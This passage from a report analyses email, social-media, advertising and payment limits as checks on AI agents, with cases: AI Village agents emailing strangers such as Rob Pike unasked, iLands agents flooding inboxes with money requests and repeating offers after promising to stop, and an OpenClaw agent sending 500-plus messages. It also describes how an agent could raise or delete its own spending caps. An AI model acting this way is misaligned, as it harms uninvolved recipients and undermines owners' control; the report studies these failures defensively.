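Some smaller services set loose limits and others set strict ones. quiet-mail advertises no daily limit and no identity check, and contrasts itself with a rival that allows 25 emails a day. It monitors for abuse and bans offenders instead. InboxAPI sets hourly and daily quotas and also limits each account's address book to five external recipients, according to its *Limits & Fair Use*. An agent with five contacts can still correspond with a few people for its owner, but it can't work through a list of strangers. It is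 unclear whether strict services can keep their customers, since an owner who wants a higher limit can easily switch to another service.

### AI Village

Willison used the public logs to reconstruct how one AI Village agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, sent its thank-you notes on Christmas Day 2025. The agent wrote to Anders Hejlsberg, the designer of several programming languages, at 10:14 a.m.; Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, at 10:28; and Rob Pike at 10:43. It had found Pike's address in the public record of a code change.

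The agent worked slowly because it used Gmail's ordinary web page. It took four sessions to email Pike, typing his address in the first, the subject line in the second and the message in the third, and clicking send in the fourth. It then checked that its sent folder had gone from 58 emails to 59. At one email every 15 minutes, it could have sent about 100 in 24 hours, or 5 percent of Google's limit. An agent connected to Gmail through a programming interface would have been faster.

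At least one other agent, running GPT-5.2, sent a thank-you note to The Carpentries, an educational non-profit. Willison doesn't say how many thank-you notes the agents sent in total.

The only sending quota known to have applied was Google's. Hawking reports in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* that the project had ten agents by then, so it could have sent 20,000 messages a day without breaking Google's limit on messages. A complaint threshold like Nylas's might have worked better, since one spam report among 59 emails is 1.7 percent, more than three times the level at which Nylas stops an account. But Pike complained on the social network Bluesky, where no mail provider would have counted the complaint.

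Public anger stopped the emails. By the time Pike's note went out, the agent was already looking for a fourth recipient and considering Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. The next day the organisers changed the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited email and messaged the agents directly. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, told Willison the agents seemed to be complying. He said the organisers should probably have acted sooner, when the agents began emailing organisations as part of an earlier goal to reduce poverty.

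The calculation of harm depends partly on how long the organisers took to intervene. They published a detailed account of the earlier emails to charities and journalists on 21 November, but did not tell the agents to stop until five weeks later. Better monitoring would not have shortened this delay, because the organisers had already noticed the behaviour but did not yet treat it as a problem.

### iLands

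iLands is a platform where people create AI agents that have a lasting identity and memory and are supposed to earn their own keep. Each agent spends tokens, an internal currency, whenever it does something. According to Codega (2026), in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, 1,000 tokens equal one dollar. The founder, Kaixin Tang, said in a post on X that new agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend about 230 a day. At that rate the starting balance lasts between two and six weeks. The token budget limits what an agent can do, but it also gives the agent a reason to ask strangers for money.

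Tang claimed more than 27,000 agents in the post. By 16 September 2026, the platform's website showed over 70,000, according to the Russian security news report *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту* (Antipov, 2026).

Many of these agents looked for work by email, offering to check an article's facts for $20, find mistakes in old maps or describe what public surveillance cameras showed. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the freelance writer Ernie Smith reports receiving more than a dozen such emails in three days, most of them offering to do his research for about $25. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Futurism's newsroom received more than a dozen over six weeks.

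Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness and welfare, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week, some within half an hour of each other (*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, 2026). Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money in some form. The agents had probably each searched for people who might sympathise with an AI and found him.

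These are recipients' rough counts. favour_ilands (2026), an agent on the platform, points out in the post *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* that Smith's own article gives several different figures. Kgomo notes in *When the Senders Are Machines* that measuring the scale would require delivery records. The emails were almost certainly real and numerous, but the total is unknown.

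Individual agents may not have sent many emails. Codega followed the public log of an agent called Valdris, which was trying to sell a short adventure for the game Dungeons & Dragons. Valdris emailed the games site Rascal News on 11 September. The next day it read another site's rules, found that the site didn't accept AI-generated work, and sent nothing. Three days later it looked up contact details for three more outlets.

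It is unclear what limits iLands placed on its agents' email at the time. Tang apologised to Sebo and said a review had found no instruction from the platform and no human coordination behind the emails. The company added an unsubscribe option that lets people refuse one agent's mail or all mail from iLands. Koebler confirmed that the unsubscribe link in the emails was working by 15 September. Tang said the company was still reviewing its rate limits, ways to stop several agents contacting the same person, and controls to make agents stop when asked.

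The unsubscribe link leaves it to recipients to stop the emails, and they can use it only after receiving at least one. It is still more reliable than an agent's promise to stop. Antipov reports that some agents promised not to write again unless they got an answer, and then repeated their offer. Neither Tang's apology nor the new link shows that the emails to new people stopped.

### Counting by sender and by recipient

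A limit on each sender would have done almost nothing for Sebo. If 40 different agents wrote to him, they made up about one in 700 of the 27,000 that Tang claimed. Even a cap of one email per agent per week, far stricter than anything Google or Microsoft applies, would have let all 40 through. In general,

emails one person can receive ≤ number of senders × limit per sender,

and with 27,000 senders the ceiling is 27,000 emails a week.

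Google and Microsoft both limit how many people one mailbox or organisation can email, but not how much mail one person receives from all senders combined. InboxAPI's address book has the same gap, because 40 agents could each use one of their five places for the same professor.

A per-recipient cap limits the total number of emails that a group of senders can send to one person. If iLands had allowed its agents to send any one stranger a single email a week between them, Sebo would have received one email instead of 40, however many agents the platform had. Some mail services already offer something similar. Molted Email's *Managed mailboxes for AI agents* describes a system for customers who run several agents. When more than one agent targets the same contact, the system removes duplicates, decides which agent is responsible for that contact and enforces a waiting period between messages.

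The AI Village case shows why a cap per recipient isn't enough by itself. Pike received one email, which even a cap of one email per recipient would have allowed. Under the same cap, an operator could email a million people once each. Limiting the total also requires a cap on senders or organisations, and protecting people like Pike requires some rule about whether agents may email strangers at all.

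Counting by recipient can also block legitimate agents. If each person can receive only one email a week from a platform, the first agent to write to someone uses up that week's limit for all the others. A sales pitch on Monday could block a correction to a medical appointment on Tuesday. Exempting people who have agreed to hear from an agent, or who wrote to it first, would solve much of this, but the platform would have to record consent and check it before each message.

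Providers have little commercial reason to protect recipients. MailChannels' *Cloudflare and Stripe have an abuse problem* argues that limits per account protect the provider's billing but do little for people who receive mail from many small agents working in parallel. MailChannels is an email company with competitors to criticise, but the iLands case supports its argument. iLands could only cap the mail that its own agents sent to each person, so a second platform with the same cap would double what that person could receive. The recipient's mail provider is the best place to keep a complete count because it handles all their incoming mail, whichever platform sent it.

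## Posting, reply, follow and message caps on social platforms

### X's daily caps

In May 2026 X cut the number of posts an unverified account can make in a day from 2,400 to 50. heise online's *X: Unverified users may only post 50 times per day* reports that an archived copy of X's help page still showed 2,400 for everyone on 5 May. Roboin Blog's *Can you only post 50 times a day on X?* (2026) dates the new wording to 15 May. Unverified accounts, which lack the checkmark X sells as part of its more expensive subscriptions, can also make 200 replies a day, so their total allowance is about a tenth of the old one. The only reason X gives is its usual one, that limits reduce server strain, but Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day* suggests that X may also want to reduce spam and bots.

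X still listed the same figures in late July. In November it raised the number of photos and videos allowed in a post from four to 20, according to Vaculík's *X rusí další zažitý limit, ještě z dob Twitteru* (2026). The cap on posts hasn't changed, but 50 posts a day can now carry 1,000 images instead of 200.

The new cap is much closer to people's normal use than Gmail's limits are. For someone who posts five times a day, the cap fell from 480 times their daily use to 10 times. Some people post far more than five times a day, and heise online found several who had already reached the cap.

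X also divides the daily allowance into half-hourly limits. According to Roboin Blog, the old limit was 50 posts per half-hour, which adds up to 2,400 a day. A faulty agent posting as fast as it could would have had to wait for the next half-hour after 50 posts. Unverified accounts now get 50 posts for the whole day. X hasn't published the new half-hourly limits. An even split would allow about one post every half-hour, too few for someone commenting on a football match, so the actual limit is probably looser.

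X says an error message will tell users which limit they have reached. But when a tester called Fukubun made 50 posts from a free account, X said only that something had gone wrong and suggested trying again. An agent that followed this suggestion would keep trying, and the cap would keep blocking its posts without the agent or its owner learning why.

The limit for verified accounts is unclear. A line further down X's help page still mentions 2,400 posts a day, which may apply to those accounts, or X may have forgotten to delete it. The first is more likely, according to Roboin Blog.

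Separate daily caps apply to direct messages (500) and follows (400). In January 2021, Twitter's help page listed the same follow cap and a higher direct message cap of 1,000.

Once an account follows 5,000 others, it may have to gain followers before X lets it follow more. The limit then depends on the account's ratio of followers to accounts followed, which X (2019) calculates separately for each account and doesn't publish. A new account following 400 others a day would reach 5,000 on its thirteenth day. After that, an agent that nobody followed back could add few or no accounts, however long it ran. The agent could make room by unfollowing accounts, but X forbids following and unfollowing large numbers of accounts to gain followers.

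Twitter introduced follow limits in 2008 because some accounts were following thousands of people to get attention. The worst followed so many that they threatened the performance of the whole system. Twitter kept the exact rule secret so that spammers couldn't plan around it, but this also means that owners of legitimate agents can't tell in advance when the platform will refuse a follow.

### Limits on whom an agent may address

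In February 2026 X began to restrict whom automated accounts may reply to, as well as how often. The rule covers replies sent through X's API, which lets software post without using the website or app. According to X's developer changelog, a program can reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned the program's account or quoted one of its posts. X also restricted automated mentions and quotes, since a program could otherwise reach a stranger by naming them in a new post. In April it removed follows, likes and quote-posts from the API for everyone except customers on its Enterprise plan.

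X's reply rule doesn't apply to Enterprise customers, according to Roboin Blog's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026). The technology writer Dwayne Cubbins says X also exempts apps it classes as public utilities.

A rule requiring permission is much harder to get around with extra accounts than a cap on numbers. Under a cap of 200 replies a day per account, ten accounts can interrupt 2,000 strangers. If each stranger has to invite an account before it can reply, adding accounts doesn't let an operator interrupt anyone uninvited. A similar rule for email would have stopped the AI Village agent's note to Rob Pike and the iLands agents' emails to Jeff Sebo, unless the recipient had written first.

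Such a rule also blocks some useful contact. If a passenger complains about a cancelled flight without mentioning the airline's account, the airline's agent can't offer help through the ordinary API. X suggests that companies that need to do this buy Enterprise access.

X's *Developer Guidelines* set further rules for automated accounts. The table compares them with the technical caps.

| Action | Daily cap for an unverified account | Rule for automated accounts |
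|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 50 | No unsolicited mentions, no identical posts across accounts |
| Replies | 200 | Only if the person engaged first, one reply per interaction |
| Direct messages | 500 | Only after the person has sent a message first |
| Follows | 400, with a ratio from 5,000 | No bulk, aggressive or automated following |

An agent that follows these rules will often have to stop well before it reaches a cap. X also requires prior approval for AI-written replies, and automated accounts must be labeled and must link to a human-managed account. Until X detects a violation, an agent can still send 500 unsolicited messages a day.

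X also charges for posting through the API. An ordinary post costs 1.5 cents and a post with a link costs 20 cents, so making 50 posts with links a day costs $10. This charge adds to the cost of using each extra account, which a cap does not.

None of this technically stops an agent that controls a web browser, as the AI Village agents do. X prohibits browser automation and permanently suspends accounts for it, but it has to detect the automation first. The reply rule also does not restrict people who copy AI-written text into the app themselves. Social Media Today points out that X encourages people to use AI by offering suggestions from its own chatbot, Grok, in the box where they write posts.

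Spammers kept automating replies after the rule took effect. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* reports that X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people. Under the cap of 200 replies a day each, that many unverified accounts could send 8.4 million replies a day. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that one spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, and that X now took 12 to 18 hours to respond to a new method. If X had blocked every method that quickly, the 40 methods would have worked for a total of 20 to 30 days.

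Bier's team also catches people by mistake. One user received a spam notice, asked for a review and got the account back about 12 hours later. Since October, X may ask an account that looks automated to pass a "liveness check" proving that a real person is using it, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). The check should make it harder to run thousands of accounts, but it is less likely to stop one faulty agent, because the agent's owner can take the check and leave the agent running.

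### Bluesky and Instagram

On Bluesky, different actions draw on the same allowance of points. Creating a record, such as a post, like or follow, uses three points, changing it uses two, and deleting it uses one. Each account can use 5,000 points an hour and 35,000 a day, so it can create at most 1,666 records an hour and 11,666 a day. An agent that reached the hourly limit every hour would use up the daily allowance in about seven hours.

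Because the allowance is shared, an agent that uses it all on posts has none left for likes. Sharing can also make a mistake harder to undo. Suppose a faulty agent creates 11,666 posts in a day. It has two points left, enough to delete two of them. Deleting the rest takes 11,664 points, a third of a day's allowance, and the owner has to wait for those points. A platform could avoid this by not counting deletions toward the allowance, though a bot could then create and delete posts more often.

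When Bluesky introduced its limits, it said they should be high enough to affect no human users but low enough to constrain spammy bots. They are so high that they mainly stop bots that try to follow every account or like every post, and a bot that annoys a few hundred people a day would never reach the limits.

Meta's publishing limit on Instagram counts only posts made through the API. According to Meta's *Instagram Platform*, an account can publish 100 of these in any 24 hours, and a post with several images counts as one. The limit was 25 when Meta (2021) announced the publishing service, and an account that reached it could continue posting in the Instagram app. On X, an agent can't get more posts by switching to another way of posting.

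| Platform | Most posts in a day | Average gap at that rate | What the platform counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, unverified account | 50, plus 200 replies | 29 minutes | All routes |
| Instagram | 100 | 14 minutes | API only |
| Bluesky | 11,666 | 7 seconds | All new records, including likes and follows |

Bluesky's cap is 233 times X's cap on original posts, so the two can't both be based on the same idea of normal human use. Bluesky tried to set a cap that no person would reach, while X set one that some people reach regularly.

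### Why a cap on posts doesn't cap reach

The number of people who see an agent's posts depends on how many posts it makes and how many people see each one:

total views = number of posts × average views per post.

A posting cap limits how many posts an agent can make, but not how many people see them. Under a cap of 50 posts a day, an agent whose posts are each seen by 40 people gets 2,000 views a day. A single post that reaches a million people gets 500 times as many.

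Ranking explains much of the difference. Social networks use software to choose which posts to show people who don't follow the author, and a post that gets early replies and likes may reach a much larger audience. Other users can also reshare it, and their reshares count against their own caps. An agent can therefore post a false claim once and have 100,000 people each share it once, without anyone coming close to a cap.

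Calculating potential harm requires a known maximum for each action. Email providers cap the number of recipients per message, but there is no such cap on how many people a public post can reach. Multiplying X's limit of 50 posts by the detection time therefore gives the number of posts, but not the number of people they can mislead. An agent with a large following can reach more people with one post than a new account can in a year.

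Platforms can limit reach directly by showing a post to fewer people. X does this to some posts, and Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach*, reports that X has given users more information about the penalties. A reach penalty can limit the damage from a post that is already published, but unlike a cap on posts, it requires the platform to judge which posts deserve it.

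### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

In 2018, after false rumours on WhatsApp had led to mob killings in India, Meta's messaging app began limiting how many chats a user could forward a message to at once. The limit was 20 in most countries and five in India. In January 2019, WhatsApp made the limit five worldwide.

De Freitas Melo and colleagues simulated the effect of forwarding limits in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019). They collected data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and used it in an epidemiological model, treating messages like a disease that spreads from person to person through groups. In the simulation, the limits slowed the spread considerably but didn't stop the most viral content from moving through public groups. These results depend on people behaving as the model assumes.

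A simpler calculation shows why a limit can slow a message without stopping it. Suppose that each forward to a chat reaches 50 new people, that one in 100 of them forwards the message again, and that everyone who forwards it uses the full limit. The number of new forwarders that each forwarder produces is

chats per forward × new people per chat × share who forward.

Suppose each chat has 50 people, and one in 100 people who receive a message forwards it to as many chats as the platform allows. With a limit of 20 chats, each forwarder produces 20 × 50 × 0.01 = 10 more, so one person's message has 100,000 new forwarders in the fifth round. With a limit of five, each produces 2.5 more, and the message takes 13 rounds to reach that number. The delay gives fact-checkers more time, but the message still spreads until it runs out of new people. With a limit of one, each forwarder produces only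 0.5 more, so the message dies out. A more gripping message that one in 20 people forwards would spread even with a limit of one, because each forwarder would produce 2.5 more.

In April 2020, WhatsApp adopted the stricter limit for messages that have passed through a chain of at least five forwards. Users can send these to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp said that its earlier limits had reduced forwarding worldwide by 25 percent, and later that month it reported a 70 percent fall in these highly forwarded messages. The 70 percent fall suggests that a limit on resharing can have a large effect in practice, larger than one might expect from the 2019 simulation of the looser limit. But WhatsApp had no comparison group, and outsiders can't easily check its figures because the messages are encrypted. The figures also don't show how many people copied the text into a new message, which WhatsApp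 would not count as a forward.

These results may not carry over to AI agents. WhatsApp limits how many chats a user can forward a message to at once, but not how many times the user can repeat the action. Most people don't bother to forward the same message repeatedly, so a small inconvenience has a large effect on them, but an agent can easily repeat the step 100 times. The limit would still slow a false message that an agent started if people did most of the forwarding. If the agent did the forwarding itself, limiting it would require a cap on its total forwards.

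### The OpenClaw messages

In late January 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, started experimenting with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that works as a personal assistant. According to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, he first had it send him a news summary every morning, then gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. It sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife, and also messaged random contacts. Boyd later changed the software's code to make it safer.

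Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (4 February 2026) doesn't mention any platform limit that stopped the agent, nor does it give the cause of the fault, how long the agent ran or who stopped it. Apple doesn't appear to publish a daily cap for iMessage. Any unpublished cap still let more than 500 messages through, though perhaps over several days.

X's daily cap of 500 direct messages would have made little difference. A cap of 100 a day would have blocked about 400 of the messages if the agent had sent them all in one day, but possibly none if it had spread them over a week. A much lower cap would inconvenience people, since some couples and group chats exchange dozens of messages a day. Because the agent shared Boyd's account, reaching the cap would also have stopped him from sending a message to explain what was happening.

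A limit on unanswered messages would fit the case better. People often text the same person 100 times in a day, but they rarely send 100 texts in a row without a reply. If Apple stopped an account after ten unanswered messages to the same person, the agent could have sent Boyd and his wife at most 20 messages in total. But a reply of "stop" would reset the count unless Apple treated it differently. Protecting the random contacts would require a separate limit on how many new conversations an account can start. A rule like X's, which requires automated accounts to wait for the other person to write first, would also have protected these contacts if Apple could tell that an agent was sending the messages.

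OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Bloomberg that the project was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understood the risks. That warning doesn't help contacts who receive the software's messages but never installed it. Kasimir Schulz, of the AI security company HiddenLayer, said the software is especially risky because it can read private data, take in content from untrusted sources, and communicate with the outside world. A message cap limits only how often it communicates.

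## Advertising spend limits

An agent running its owner's ads may encounter a budget, a spending limit set by the platform, and a billing threshold. These are easy to confuse, but they give very different protection.

### Budgets, imposed limits and billing thresholds

A budget is the amount an advertiser chooses to spend on a campaign (a group of ads with a shared goal). An imposed limit is the most a platform lets a whole account spend in a day, regardless of the advertiser's budgets. A billing threshold is the unpaid balance at which the platform charges the advertiser's card.

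| | Who sets it | What happens when spending reaches it | Can an agent with account access raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Advertiser | The campaign slows or stops | Yes, if it can edit campaigns |
| Imposed limit | Platform | All ads stop until the next day | No |
| Billing threshold | Platform, sometimes adjusted by the advertiser | The platform charges the card | Sometimes |

A spending limit is an action quota only if the platform sets it. The platform also enforces budgets set by the advertiser, but an agent that can edit a campaign can usually raise that campaign's budget. It can also create more campaigns, each with its own budget, and Meta lets a regular advertising account hold up to 6,000 campaigns.

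An advertiser on Meta can also cap an account's total spending. According to Meta's *Ad Account*, all campaigns pause when spending reaches this cap. But a single API request can reset the running total to zero or delete the cap. Like the daily caps that owners can set at Nylas, this cap is reliable only if the agent can't change it.

Spending limits that Google imposes are harder to remove. It applies them to some accounts whose advertisers haven't yet verified their identity, and to accounts it suspects of breaking its rules. To get a limit removed, the advertiser has to submit documents, which Google can take seven business days to review, or run ads that follow Google's policies while Google investigates.

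A billing threshold doesn't limit spending. An account with a $200 threshold can spend $2,000 in a month, and Google will charge the card ten times. Google's *Automatic payments* says some advertisers can raise their own threshold, up to an amount Google recommends. Dash.fi's *How to Increase Your Meta Ads Billing Threshold* describes a similar request at Meta. An agent that controls its owner's browser could probably do either. The owner would then get fewer warnings, because $2,000 of unwanted ads causes 40 card charges at a $50 threshold but only four at $500.

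### How a daily budget evens out over a month

Google treats a daily budget as an average. Most campaigns can cost up to twice the daily budget on any one day and up to 30.4 times the daily budget (30.4 is the average number of days in a month) in a calendar month, according to Google's *About spending limits*. Google spends more on days when many people are searching and less on other days to compensate. Advertisers can't opt out of this, according to Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget*.

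Meta may spend up to 75 percent more than an advertiser's daily budget on one day, but no more than seven times that budget in a week, according to a message to advertisers quoted in Jon Loomer Digital's *Increased Budget Flexibility*. The software company Zenvia says the week runs from Sunday to Saturday. ChatGPT's advertising system may spend up to twice the daily budget in one day and up to seven times the daily budget in seven days, according to OpenAI's *Daily budgets*.

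If an advertiser's budget is $100 a day, Google can charge at most $200 in one day and $3,040 in a month. Meta can charge at most $175 in one day and $700 in a week. Meta's monthly maximum can be higher than Google's because weeks don't line up with months. For example, a 30-day month that starts on a Wednesday contains the last four days of one week, three full weeks and the first five days of another week. Meta can reach the $700 weekly limit in four days at $175, so it could charge for five full weeks in that month, or $3,500. This is very unlikely, since it would have to spend nothing on the other days of the two split weeks.

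Google's limits strictly cap what an advertiser is billed, but not how many ads are shown. In Google's example, a campaign with a budget of $10 gets $23 worth of clicks in a day. The advertiser pays $20 and Google covers the other $3, but people have still seen the extra ads.

Some campaigns have no daily limit. If an advertiser pays only for conversions, such as completed purchases, Google could charge the full $3,040 in a day. Google also offers a total budget for campaigns lasting three to 90 days, which limits overall spending but not spending on any one day.

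An agent's typing error can raise these limits immediately. On the day of a change, Google's daily limit is twice the highest budget set that day, according to Google's *How budget changes take effect*. Suppose an agent enters $1,000 instead of $100. Even if the owner corrects the mistake within an hour, the daily limit stays at $2,000 until the day ends. Suppose instead that nobody notices, the campaign has already spent $2,000 that month, and ten days remain. The monthly limit rises from $3,040 to

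$2,000 + 10 × $1,000 = $12,000.

### Why established accounts are worth stealing

Platforms often start new advertisers on low limits and raise them as the advertisers pay their bills and follow the rules. Many new accounts on Meta have a limit of $50 a day, according to Jon Loomer Digital's *Is a Daily Spending Limit stopping your ads from delivering?*. The limit should rise over time if the account stays in good standing, and verifying the business may speed this up. Billing thresholds rise too. In an example from Google, a new account's threshold goes from $50 to $200 once its costs reach $50 within the month.

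A low starting limit can hold back a legitimate agent. Meta doesn't appear to document where advertisers can see the limit, so Jon Loomer Digital suggests looking for the amount at which spending levels off each day. An agent promoting a new shop could mistake the limit for a lack of customer interest and rewrite ads that were working.

The same system makes an established account more valuable to a thief. Suppose it takes three days to stop fraudulent ads. In that time, a thief can spend $150 through a new account limited to $50 a day, or $15,000 through an established account limited to $5,000 a day. The thief may also be able to charge it all to the owner's card.

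Gurley and Allen (2026), in *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*, interviewed people who had fought fraud inside large platforms. They wrote it at the Integrity Institute, a think tank, for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The interviewees said that thieves look for accounts that have advertised before but get little attention from their owners, such as the account of a musician who bought ads years earlier. Thieves prefer these to the accounts of large companies, which monitor theirs more closely. If the musician's card is still linked to the account, a thief can advertise for free until somebody notices. The account's verified status and history also make the platform slower to act against it.

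Platforms look for sudden changes in spending, location, device or language. The interviewees stressed that one signal is never enough, since honest users move house and replace their cards. A legitimate agent could produce several signals at once if it logs in from a data centre and changes every campaign within minutes. A thief who keeps spending close to the account's usual level would be harder to spot.

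When a platform suspects that an account has been hijacked, the account may keep spending on ads while it waits for review. The platform can freeze payments, but it usually wants clear proof of fraud first.

Documented cases that give both the amount lost and the detection time are hard to find for advertising accounts. One reason may be that thieves often use stolen accounts for unpaid posts instead, as one of Gurley and Allen's interviewees observed. In the clearest case, from Reuters' reporting on Meta (reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*), someone hijacked a Canadian air force recruiter's personal Facebook account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. After about a month, a former colleague told her he had lost C$40,000 (about US$28,000). She estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline, and by then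 at least four other military colleagues had lost money. Meta declined to comment. An advertising limit would not have helped, because the thief didn't need to buy ads.

### How agents reach advertising accounts

Until recently, an owner who wanted an agent to run ads had to write custom code or let it use a browser. Several platforms now offer official connectors based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give AI models access to tools. PPC Land's *Meta opens ads MCP to any app cutting integration code to zero* (2026) reports that Google released one in October 2025 and Amazon began testing one a month later. Meta opened its advertising system to Claude and ChatGPT in April 2026. In July, it extended access to any developer with a Meta app, although it must first review the apps of developers who manage other businesses' data (Meta, 2026).

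The current release of Google's connector is read-only, according to Google's *MCP server*, so an agent can use it to analyse a campaign but not to raise a budget. Meta's and X's connectors let agents create and edit campaigns.

Meta and X create new campaigns paused. X describes this as safe by default, because a campaign spends nothing until someone activates it. But X also gives the agent a tool to activate campaigns, and Meta's *Ad creation and management* lists a similar one, along with a tool for editing existing campaigns. The initial pause gives the owner a chance to check the ads and protects against an agent that fails halfway through setup, but it doesn't stop an agent that wrongly concludes that the ads should run.

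Permissions are a stronger safeguard than spend limits. On X, an owner can grant permission to read but not to write, and the platform will refuse any attempt to change a campaign. Meta also lets the owner choose between read and manage access, and change that choice later. X lists no permission for preparing ads without launching them. Meta's account roles include one called "draft", which may allow this.

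X's access tokens, the credentials an agent uses to connect, expire after about two hours unless the owner grants permission to renew them. X recommends always granting this permission. Without it, the owner would have to sign in again every two hours, but a faulty agent could change campaigns for only about two hours before losing access, unless the owner signed in again. Any ads it had already started would continue to run.

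Neither Meta nor X appears to set a separate spending limit for agents, so the account's ordinary limits apply. An agent may be able to change some of these limits itself. Meta's *Get started* tells developers who create their own access token to include general permission to manage ads. An agent with that token could probably bypass the connector and delete the account's spending cap through an ordinary API request to Meta.

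Owners can at least find out what an agent did, because Meta's *Ads MCP Server* includes access to a log of account changes. Checking the log every day would help owners detect unwanted changes sooner, but it would be safer not to have the same agent check it.

### Harm to people who see the ads

A spending cap limits how much the advertiser can lose. It protects people who see a fraudulent ad much less, because ads cost little compared with what a victim can lose.

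Figures from Reuters allow a rough estimate. Internal Meta documents from late 2024 estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, and that these ads earned Meta about $7 billion a year. The price per view was therefore about

$7 billion ÷ (15 billion × 365) = $0.0013.

At that price, a new account limited to $50 a day could show scam ads about 39,000 times a day. If one view in 10,000 led somebody to lose $500, victims would lose about $2,000 a day, or 40 times what the ads cost. The recruiter's former colleague lost $28,000, which is as much as such an account could spend on ads in 560 days.

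Halving the spending limit would still roughly halve the number of views, but some frauds need very few. One of Gurley and Allen's interviewees said illegal sellers "want 1000 highly targeted views in 10 minutes" and then to disappear. At the average price above, 1,000 views cost $1.28. Precise targeting probably costs more, but even at 20 times that price, the seller would stay within a $50 limit.

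Scams also take longer to detect than overspending. An advertiser can see unexpected charges on a bill, but someone who orders a counterfeit product may not discover the fraud until it arrives two weeks later. By then the buyer may be unable to find the ad to report it. Gurley and Allen's interviewees suggested that platforms let users look back through the ads they have seen. They also recommended a delay before a new account can reach a large audience. This would limit views directly, but a thief with an established account could avoid it.

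The effect of a spending limit depends on how the platform enforces its rules against fraud. According to Reuters, Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95 percent certain that they were committing fraud, and charged other suspected scammers higher prices in its ad auctions. If a penalty doubled the price, an account limited to $50 a day could buy only half as many views. A scammer without a tight limit could pay more to reach the same audience. Meta said that tests after the pricing change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

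Meta gave large advertisers more leeway. According to one document, a small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it. According to others, some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had together brought in $67 million a month, an average of more than $500,000 a day each. Any spending limits on those campaigns were far too high to protect the people who saw them.

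Meta projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of its revenue that year, or $16 billion. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents containing this projection gave a selective view and that the estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

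Platforms have a financial reason to be lenient, since they earn money from scam ads until the ads are removed. Gurley and Allen point out that a shop usually pays a fee when a customer disputes a purchase, but an advertising platform pays nothing when a viewer disputes a purchase from one of its advertisers. The interviewees thought fraud would still hurt platforms in the long run by driving away users and honest advertisers.

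Stronger enforcement can greatly reduce banned advertising. In the second half of 2024, a dedicated Meta team cut the share of the company's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19 percent to 9 percent. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered its closure.

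## Payment velocity checks and transfer caps

An agent that shops with its owner's card faces few published quotas. The card's credit limit is a hard cap, but it is usually much larger than any one purchase. The agent is more likely to first trigger a velocity check, a fraud rule that counts recent payment attempts by card, device, address or account and reacts to unusual bursts. India's main payment system instead sets hard caps on how much software may spend for its owner, which limit losses much more firmly.

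### How a velocity check works

An online shop usually sets up velocity checks through its payment processor. Under PayPal's *Risk Threshold Rules*, the shop chooses a field that payments have in common (such as a billing postcode), a window over which PayPal counts those payments, and a threshold count that triggers the rule. Each rule has one field, but a shop can create as many rules as it likes.

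The payment company Checkout.com lets shops write rules as short formulas. One example in *Create risk rules and lists* is

velocity(card_number, 30d, declined) > 1.

When a new payment arrives, the system counts the failed payments made to the shop with the same card number in the past 30 days. The rule applies if there are two or more.

Payment companies differ in what they count as an attempt. If a shopper gives up on the bank's verification page, PaynetEasy counts that as a declined payment. An agent that can't get past that page could therefore trigger a rule without buying anything. Adyen leaves out subscriptions and other recurring payments unless the shop chooses to include them, so an agent that keeps renewing unwanted subscriptions might never trigger a rule.

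The effect of a velocity check also depends on its time window. Elecsnet's *Transaction Filters* describes a sliding window with a limit of ten declines in 60 minutes, so the eleventh triggers the rule. PayPal's window lasts at most 178 minutes, after which the count returns to zero. If a faulty agent bought one unwanted item every hour, PayPal's count would never exceed three, so it would never reach a threshold of five, although the agent would make 24 purchases a day.

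The shop also decides what happens when a rule triggers. It can have Stripe block the payment, place it in review, or request 3D Secure, in which the cardholder's bank may ask the cardholder to confirm the payment. Stripe still charges the customer when a payment is in review, but the shop can look at the order, perhaps before sending the goods.

### One rule and three customers

Suppose a shop requests 3D Secure whenever a card has already had five payment attempts there in the past 60 minutes, and the bank always asks for confirmation.

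| Customer | What happens within the hour | Attempts per card | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal shopper | Mistypes the security code, pays on the second try, then buys one more item | 3 | No check |
| Shopping agent | Places eight separate orders in two minutes for a school trip | 8 | The last three need the owner's approval |
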